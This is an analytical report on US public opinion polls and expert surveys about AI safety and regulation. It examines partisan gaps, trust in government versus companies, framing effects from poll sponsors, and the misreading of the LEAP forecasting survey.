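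The same gap appears for issues that have been on the national agenda for decades. In April 2026, Pew asked 5,103 adults which problems were very big for the country. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports that health care costs and the budget deficit were among the leading answers. In Gallup's open question that month, only 3% named healthcare and 2% named the deficit. So a low share in Gallup's poll doesn't show that people are indifferent to AI safety or that their answers to Fox News were insincere, though it does suggest that few would choose a candidate mainly on that issue.

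### What people mean by safety

A voter who calls AI regulation urgent could be thinking of layoffs, scams, children talking to chatbots or machines that nobody can switch off. Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 give the most detail on this, because they asked about AI's likely impact over the next ten years in 13 areas. These are the seven in which the largest shares expected a negative impact, from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

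| Area | Expected a negative impact | Expected a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Mental health and well-being* | 48% | 17% |
| Creative arts* | 43% | 22% |

*Annenberg asked about these two areas in February and March, and about the others in June and July.

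Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting a positive impact and 16% a negative one. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that privacy was also the top concern in an April Fox News poll, where 63% of voters said AI hurts it and 13% said AI helps. Jobs came next, with 56% saying AI hurts them and 21% saying it helps.

Annenberg's 13 areas included neither fraud nor the loss of human control. People afraid of scammers who clone a relative's voice might have expressed that under privacy and data security, but no area covered the fear of AI systems escaping human control. The survey therefore can't show whether people worry more about privacy than about losing control of AI.

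In AP-NORC's poll, the closest comparison, people considered human control and protecting workers about equally important. But "human control" could mean several things. One respondent might want engineers to be able to shut down a dangerous system, while another might want a doctor rather than a computer to make the final decision about treatment. CBS News found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is clearer evidence that many Americans have dangerous systems in mind.

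One person can also have several of these worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, put job losses first, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks on the road day and night. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. A law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities might ease that second worry, but it would not address job losses.

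#### Jobs in general and one's own job

Job loss is the best documented of these worries. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar share in March, 7 in 10, and a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults found 65% in May.

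People are less worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below 71%. In Annenberg's first survey, 41% of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The three questions differ in time span and in what counts as harm, so part of the gap comes from the wording. Even so, many people seem to expect job losses from AI to happen mostly to others or mostly later, which may be another reason few name it as today's biggest problem.

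### Party and age

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in almost every poll, but majorities of both usually gave the same answer:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
| AI is advancing too fast (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 77% | 53% |
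| Protect the public rather than promote innovation (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% |

The gap on the Annenberg question may partly reflect views of President Trump, since Democrats have a reason to say that a Republican government has done too little. The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of all respondents thought there would have been no difference.

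Annenberg's figures for independents are less certain. In its press release, 72% of them thought the government had done too little, but in its later tables for the same survey, the figure is 61%. The tables count people who didn't state a party as independents, which may explain the difference. The group had only 162 people, so even if the two figures agreed, the margin of error would be around ten points.

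Age differences are harder to interpret, because older people are more likely to call AI regulation urgent but younger people expect more harm from AI. In the Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Protecting the public came ahead of innovation for 88% of the older group and 66% of the younger group. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI's impact on the country would be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. For AI's impact on employment, the figures were 69% and 50%.

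Annenberg also found that 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest said the government had done too little, which doesn't support the idea that young people are gloomy about AI but doubt that regulation would help. Polls on the pace of AI conflict too. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while Fox News found in January that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than the youngest voters to say AI was moving too fast. Fox News interviews only registered voters, which leaves out many young adults, and the age groups in all these polls are small. The evidence that young people expect more harm is fairly good, but it isn't clear which generation finds AI safety more urgent.

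### Has concern grown since 2023?

Since December 2022, Pew has asked people, in the same words, how they feel overall about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The latest survey, from 22 to 28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of ±1.8 points.

| Field dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
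|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern rose 14 points in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and has hardly changed since. But AI researchers' support for more safety research barely changed between 2022 and 2023. Most researchers already knew what language models could do, while ChatGPT was probably the first one that much of the public had tried or read about.

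Public worry about AI may have grown since 2023 even though Pew's trend line has stayed flat. Pew's question measures whether concern outweighs excitement, not how strong either feeling is. A man who was slightly uneasy about chatbots in 2023 and is now very worried about AI's effect on his daughter's career would give the same answer both times.

Questions that measure how strongly people feel about AI do show some increase in concern. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. In Rutgers University surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But the rise hasn't been steady. In surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026, especially among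 young adults.

Annenberg could track changes in individuals' views because 1,241 people answered both of its 2026 surveys. Between the spring and the summer, the share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance. The average answer about AI's impact on the country barely moved, but many individuals changed theirs. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64. Many people therefore seem to hold their views on AI fairly loosely, and a major accident or a well-run campaign could still shift them.

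Opinion did change sharply on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Annenberg found that opposition to building them in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months.

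## Whom the public wants in charge

Most Americans want the government involved in AI, but far fewer trust it to make the decisions. The clearest evidence comes from a very large poll that an AI company paid for. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of these, 71% said the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI. Respondents also said whom they trusted to make decisions about developing and using it:

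| Institution | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Because the same people answered both questions, we can calculate that at least 32% of respondents wanted government involved but didn't trust any level of it to decide. This minimum assumes that everyone who trusted a level of government was among the 71% who wanted it involved, and that nobody trusted more than one level. The true share is probably higher.

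These views are compatible. A resident may think the city council is incompetent and still want the council, not the builder, to inspect a new block of flats. But "involved" can also mean a small role. When Anthropic asked about eight areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

### Writing the rules and testing the systems

Gallup looked at these two jobs separately in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. There was much less agreement about who should write them, according to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*:

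| Who should do it | Create the rules | Test systems before release |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies working together | 53% | – |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | – | 72% |

The two columns add up to 123% and 157%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. While 54% chose the government, the other 46% therefore don't necessarily want to keep it out. Still, about 43% of respondents wanted rules but didn't choose the government to write them. Some people chose both the government and companies working together, which makes sense because companies could agree on a test for whether a model helps people make weapons, and the government could then require everyone to use it.

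In the same survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if this meant fewer rules.

Independent experts were the most popular choice for testing by a wide margin, and they also came first in Anthropic's poll. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of respondents supported requiring companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent reviewers before deployment. Some of this popularity may come from the word "independent", because none of the three pollsters said who would appoint or pay the experts. Many people might not consider a chemist employed by a developer or a government laboratory independent, even if the chemist knew enough to test a model. Only a government could force an unwilling company to let outside experts examine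 its model.

### When people can choose only one

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 61% chose some part of government to oversee AI, more than twice the 28% who chose the technology industry, although Balara describes voters as divided. The industry was the most common single answer only because the government's supporters were split among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten voters wanted no regulation at all.

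In May 2026, Fox News instead let voters rate each body separately. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The industry's three-point lead over the federal government could easily be chance. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, as it was for the expert panel that rated developers and governments highest. A voter who wants companies to pay for the harm they cause might give the industry a great deal of responsibility without wanting it to write its own rules.

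Researchers at RAND, a research institute, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Of the respondents, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. This survey offered a wider choice, including the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight.

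The most common answer was "none of the above". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) treats this as having no opinion, but it could just as well mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. The difference matters because people with no opinion may accept whatever arrangement Congress chooses, while those who distrust every institution may resist any arrangement. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups.

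More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are open to shared oversight. However, managing and operating an AI system isn't the same as overseeing it. Someone might want an airline to fly the planes and a government agency to inspect them, and respondents to the RAND question had no way to express a similar view about AI.

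### Why people choose a government they doubt

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26% therefore had little or no confidence in either.

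Other pollsters found much the same. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). Two thirds of adults surveyed in May thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, 2026, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*).

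The overall figures in Pew's surveys changed little between 2024 and 2026, but the parties swapped places:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Pew did the first survey while Joe Biden was president and the second under Donald Trump, so the answers partly reflect what people think of whoever is in office. But party loyalty doesn't explain most of the doubt, because in both years more than half of people in the president's own party lacked confidence in the government on AI. A new president would probably change which party worries more and leave most of the public unconvinced.

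Much of this doubt reflects a general distrust of institutions rather than a view about AI. In June 2026, only 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 27% for the presidency (Gallup, 2026). People who distrust Congress on healthcare and the budget have little reason to expect it to do better on AI, which most members know less about.

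Most AI experts also lack confidence in the government and in companies. In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts, and 53% of them lacked confidence in the government, compared with 62% of the public. For companies, the figures were 55% and 59%. Experts and the public differed much more in their general outlook, with 47% of the experts but only 11% of the public more excited than concerned about AI. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts who worked for one. The two groups of experts had similar views of the government.

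People who lack confidence in the government may still want it to regulate AI. In the same 2024 surveys, both the experts and the public worried more that the government would do too little about AI than that it would do too much. Even among Republicans, 55% worried more about too little regulation. Someone may have no confidence in officials because they seem too slow or too close to the industry, and want much stricter rules for that reason.

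Voters may also choose the government because they like technology companies even less. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of voters called big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% had chosen technology companies and 58% government. In the Verasight survey, 43% of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

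The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found similar reasoning when it surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation can harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. The programme's director, Steven Kull, concluded that people are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without limits.

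### People who don't know

Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. It asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives these results, and the last column shows what happens if we leave out everyone who was unsure:

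| Answer | All respondents | Only those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 49% | 75% |
| AI companies | 16% | 25% |
| Not sure | 35% | – |

A third of the public has no view on who should have the final say, and the government leads by about three to one among the rest. It is safer to report both figures than to give only the government's share. That share is less than half of all Americans, which can make the unsure look like opponents, but it rises to three quarters if they are left out.

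Failing to account for unsure respondents can also suggest differences between groups that aren't there. Among respondents who chose a side, about 75% of both those under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 wanted the government to have the final say. As a share of all respondents, the figures were 58% for the younger group and 44% for the older group, because 22% of the younger group were unsure, compared with 42% of the older group.

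A related question asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. Most (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's article about the survey, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reports in a heading that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic. The ratio is right, but the article leaves out the 56%. Those people may well have views on whom to trust in general, since they said only that they didn't know enough about this case.

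The same respondents gave far more decisive answers when Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" option. For example, 80% supported letting the federal government stop companies from releasing any AI system "found to pose a risk". At least 31% of respondents must have supported this power without saying that the government should have the final say in a dispute. Some of them were probably unsure but had to pick an answer. Others may have noticed that the question about blocking a release assumes somebody has already found a risk, while in a dispute the two sides disagree about whether there is one.

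Opinions may also depend on which side is being more careful. Verasight's question didn't say whether the government or the company wanted the stricter safeguards. In February 2026, the think tank ITIF (2026) polled Americans about a dispute in which Anthropic wanted to restrict uses of its technology and the government objected. 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. Respondents also thought, by 53% to 29%, that AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People could consistently want the more careful side to prevail, whether that is the government or the company. If many people think this way, a general question about who should have the final say can't capture their opinion.

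### Mandatory standards against the alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters produced some of the largest majorities for regulation. Voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory standards won each time they were on offer:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
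| Mandatory standards | A ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons and AI systems "evading human control". The wording mentions these two frightening dangers only in the option that offers protection against them, so mandatory standards were likely to win.

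The answer options behind the 78% and 66% results don't mention any cost of regulation, such as slower innovation or higher prices, although the AI Policy Institute says in its report that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Other questions in the poll do give both sides' arguments, and support is lower in most of them. For example, 59% of voters supported government testing of AI models and 23% opposed it after reading that testing could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI.

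Support for government regulation also shrinks when the alternative is more realistic. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 70 points, but required review to voluntary review by 43, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 38. Even the last comparison slightly favored the government option, because voters read that companies would judge whether they met their own standards. The description of the government option included no comparable drawback, although two thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI well.

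Earlier questions may also have contributed to this result. If voters saw the questions in the published order, they had to agree or disagree with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems, and only then chose between regulation and no regulation.

Another pair of questions shows how much answers depend on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards, so the institute sensibly interprets the first result as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for a ban. Likewise, some of the 78% who chose mandatory standards may have been rejecting no regulation and might have accepted something milder.

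Still, a majority favoured oversight in every version, including those that gave the arguments against it. The poll is good evidence that more voters want binding rules than don't, but it doesn't reliably show that nearly eight in ten do.

### What sponsors get from their polls

The AI Policy Institute, which designed and ran the poll, has an interest in this result because it uses such findings to press for legislation. It named its report *The AI Safety Majority*, and in its *New Polling* (2026), about voters in closely contested districts, a spokesperson says that people "want lawmakers to act". According to a chart title in the June report, every oversight measure tested gets at least 65% among Republicans. The chart leaves out government-led standards, which 61% of Republicans chose, and shared international standards, which 49% supported, though both figures appear elsewhere in the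 report.

The institute points out that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. This eases concern about the volunteers who answer the institute's polls. But YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison can't show whether the wording is fair.

Sponsors on the other side do the same kind of thing. The best example is the argument over whether American states should be free to pass their own AI laws. TechNet, an association of technology companies, wants a single national policy. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of big technology companies. Each published a poll in which the public agreed with it:

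| Sponsor | In favour of state laws | Against state laws | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 29% wanted "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% wanted a single national policy | Not offered |
| Tech Oversight Project | 57% wanted states to be able to address local needs | 24% wanted to prohibit state laws | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute | 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 50% wanted this until Congress acts | 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI | 14% |

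TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published its results two months later. Public opinion probably didn't reverse in between. Suppose a voter wants one national AI law but thinks her state should protect people until Congress passes it. She would choose the single national policy in TechNet's poll, the states' right to pass laws in the Tech Oversight Project's poll, and the temporary arrangement in the AI Policy Institute's. Both campaigns could count her as a supporter even though her opinion hadn't changed. Half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose the temporary arrangement.

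TechNet also asked voters its question twice, before and after a series of questions that mostly presented arguments for a national policy, such as the warning that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Support rose only from 71% to 75%, so TechNet's initial framing of the choice seems to have mattered much more than the arguments that followed. TechNet put the 75% figure at the top of its findings.

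It also reported that most Americans don't want state and local authorities to set security standards for AI. But 68% of voters agreed only that these authorities may lack the necessary knowledge and should not set *national* security standards. Someone who wants Texas to regulate AI in Texas could easily agree with that.

Anthropic's poll found that only 15% of people trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. That result is unflattering to Anthropic, but the company also linked the poll to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous systems. The low trust in companies is believable because Pew, which has no such proposals to promote, also found widespread doubt about them. Results deserve the same confidence when sponsors with opposing interests both report them. TechNet and the AI Policy Institute disagree about state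 laws, but in each of their polls about half of voters wanted Congress to act, either by making the decisions on AI policy (49%) or by replacing state rules with federal ones (50%).

### Working with other countries

Americans are more divided about working with other countries on AI. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of its closest allies, and 14% alone. But when Fox News asked in May 2026 whether the country should coordinate with others on regulating AI or act independently, voters split 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured independence.

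The word "allies" probably explains part of the difference, since "other countries" could include China. Developing a technology with allies also sounds more attractive than letting foreign governments influence American rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters read that shared safety standards could give foreign governments influence over US companies while China continued without restrictions. Even so, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them.

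These are all American opinions, and people elsewhere face a different choice. The United States can regulate most of the leading AI companies directly because they are based there. A voter in Kenya or Portugal may trust the national government more than Americans trust theirs and still prefer an international body, because Kenyan or Portuguese law can do little about how a company in California trains its models.

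## What the surveys can show about agreement among practitioners

Most experts agree that AI safety deserves more work, but they agree much less about which risks come first and what to do about them. These are the main surveys of people who work on AI, its risks or national security, with one central question from each:

| Survey | Who was asked | Answers | Field dates | Question | Main result |
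|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | September–October 2019 | How much priority should AI safety have? | 68% wanted more |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI venues | 1,329 | 5–24 October 2023 | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 70% said more |
| University College London | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 3,718 | 20 June–22 July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% |
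| Field | Mostly authors at NeurIPS | 111 | Probably summer 2024 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | About 78% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 | 2024 | How confident are you in the US government to regulate AI? | 53% lacked confidence |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Technical safety specialists | 53 | 21 December 2024–4 March 2025 | Which research would reduce severe harm, and would $10 million advance it? | Forecasting and testing for dangerous abilities came top |
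| Field, Douglas and Krueger | Leading AI researchers, in interviews | 25 | August–September 2025 | Which risks are most severe and urgent? | 20 named the automation of AI research |
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in AI risk | 272 | September–November 2025 | How responsible is each group for dealing with each risk? | AI developers and governments most responsible |
| Summit on Existential Security | Invited attendees | 59 | February 2026 | Which problems should get more or fewer resources? | 43 wanted more for preventing AI-enabled human takeover |
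| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security professionals | 111 | 30 April–15 July 2026 | Should AI development favour speed or safety? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |

The experts differed over which danger matters most, whether technical research or policy needs the extra money, and how fast AI should advance.

Only the 2019 and 2023 surveys asked nearly the same question, so these results shouldn't simply be added together. Some people may also have answered more than one survey. A researcher who presented a paper at NeurIPS and posted it on arXiv could have received invitations to several of them, so similar results aren't fully independent evidence. Any claim that practitioners agree also depends on who answered and how long ago, what form their answers took, and how accurately others reported them.

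### One sentence put to three groups

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like work on pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters and researchers later put the same sentence to three other groups, whose answers Kestin and Soares compare:

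| Group | Date | Respondents | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience, afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The wording was the same each time, so it can't explain a gap of more than 50 points. Kestin and Soares suggest that people may give AI risk more priority as the technology advances. This may explain part of the gap, but the undergraduates answered after the voters and were 30 points less likely to agree. Differences between the groups probably matter more. The name "Harvard" is a poor guide to who attended the talk, since only four of the 89 people there were undergraduates and about half worked outside universities.

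Kestin and Soares asked the same people the same questions before and after the event, so a change in who answered can't explain the results. But they had no comparison group that heard a different talk. About 180 people attended. They excluded 24 people who answered only afterwards and 40 who answered only beforehand, some of whom may have left unconvinced.

The rise in agreement from 93% to 96% amounts to two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of one range. The mean rose by six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Before anyone spoke, agreement with the statement was already 23 points higher in the audience than among voters, so who attended seems to have affected the level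 of agreement much more than what they heard.

None of these groups was a sample of AI researchers, but experts' answers also depend on which experts someone asks. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
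| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The existential risk experts' median was more than 12 times the superforecasters', and the two groups' intervals don't overlap. The differences among the three groups of experts may be due to chance, since their intervals are wide and only 15 people were general existential risk experts.

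In another 2022 survey, 64% of 327 researchers who had published at language technology conferences disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The other 36% agreed. The question was about AI's own decisions, so it may have excluded a person using AI to make a weapon. Still, anyone who cites Field's 78% as the view of "AI researchers" should explain why it represents them better than this 36% does.

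### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The answer format can have an even larger effect. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Bouchard (2025) notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

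In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government that believed the 5% figure would treat extinction as an emergency, but it might reasonably give road safety higher priority if it believed the lower one.

Both formats can bias the answers. People asked for a percentage may write 5% to mean "unlikely", because few people use percentages with several zeros after the decimal point. If the question first gives odds for comparison, such as 1 in 300,000 for lightning, they may start from that figure and decide that extinction must be even rarer.

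If AI researchers answer in the same way, the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys could mean almost nothing. Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, doubts that it does. Besides the point that people who mean a tiny chance would round it to 0% or 1%, Grace gives three reasons:

- Many researchers gave 10% or more. If 5% really means a tiny chance, it's unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
- Grace knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect. Even if others find it too, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
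- If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates for good, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers. In fact, their numbers were similar or somewhat higher.

The first reason is fairly good, although the people who wrote 10% may also have used percentages loosely. The last is weaker, because people who already worry about AI are likely to think about it more, which could hide any reduction in worry that comes from careful thought.

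The format of a question also affects researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others were asked for the probability that machines would reach this point within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied 34 years. These estimates differ by a factor of two rather than 750,000, but they come from the same population as the 5%.

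AI Impacts already randomly assigns different versions of its questions, so it could settle much of this argument by asking half of its next respondents for odds. Until someone does that, the 5% is better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large they think it is. Comparisons between groups that answered in the same format, like Karger's experts and superforecasters, are more reliable than the groups' estimates. The problem doesn't affect the finding that 70% wanted more safety research, because that question didn't ask for a probability.

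### When a share became a probability

Even a clear survey answer can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. In 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer.

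The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. But the institute reported that the average expert thought there was a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

These are different quantities. Bouchard compares them to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher chance than 55% of winning. In the same way, two panellists can give the same answer while holding very different beliefs about AI:

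- Marta thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her average is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 10, or 25%.
- Ken thinks rapid progress is almost impossible, but he expects a quarter of the panel to be easily impressed. He also answers 25%.

The right answer also depends on how the institute scores forecasts. It penalises the square of each error, which makes 25% Marta's best answer. If it penalised the size of each error without squaring it, she would do better to answer 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Probably few panellists worked this out. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, reports that at least one experienced forecaster admitted misreading the question. Nobody can now tell how many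 of the others were predicting votes and how many were giving their own probability of rapid progress.

Bouchard raised this problem on 20 November 2025. A co-author of the report had already defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgement can stand in for the truth. But by 2 December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

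The institute asked about votes for a sensible reason: people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced, but anyone will be able to count the panel's answers and check who predicted them best. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned only one of 18 questions. But that question was the closest to what most readers want to know: whether AI will transform the world soon. A better survey would ask experts first for their own probability and then for their prediction of the vote.

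People who repeat a result don't always see the correction. A December blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gives the 23% as a probability rather than a share of experts. The press release for the national security survey made the opposite mistake, turning a median probability of 33% into 33% of respondents. Both mistakes make it hard to tell whether experts disagree with one another or share the same uncertainty. Experts disagree completely if 23% of them are certain of rapid progress and the rest are certain it won't happen, but they agree completely if they all give it a 23% chance.

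Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The same report author replied that panellists who expected less progress than that could still choose "slow" as the best match, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Experts who disagree about what AI can do today are unlikely to mean the same thing when they call a future risk urgent.

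### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The other six included solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

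It took about three years. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and perhaps what had been the most famous open question in mathematics.

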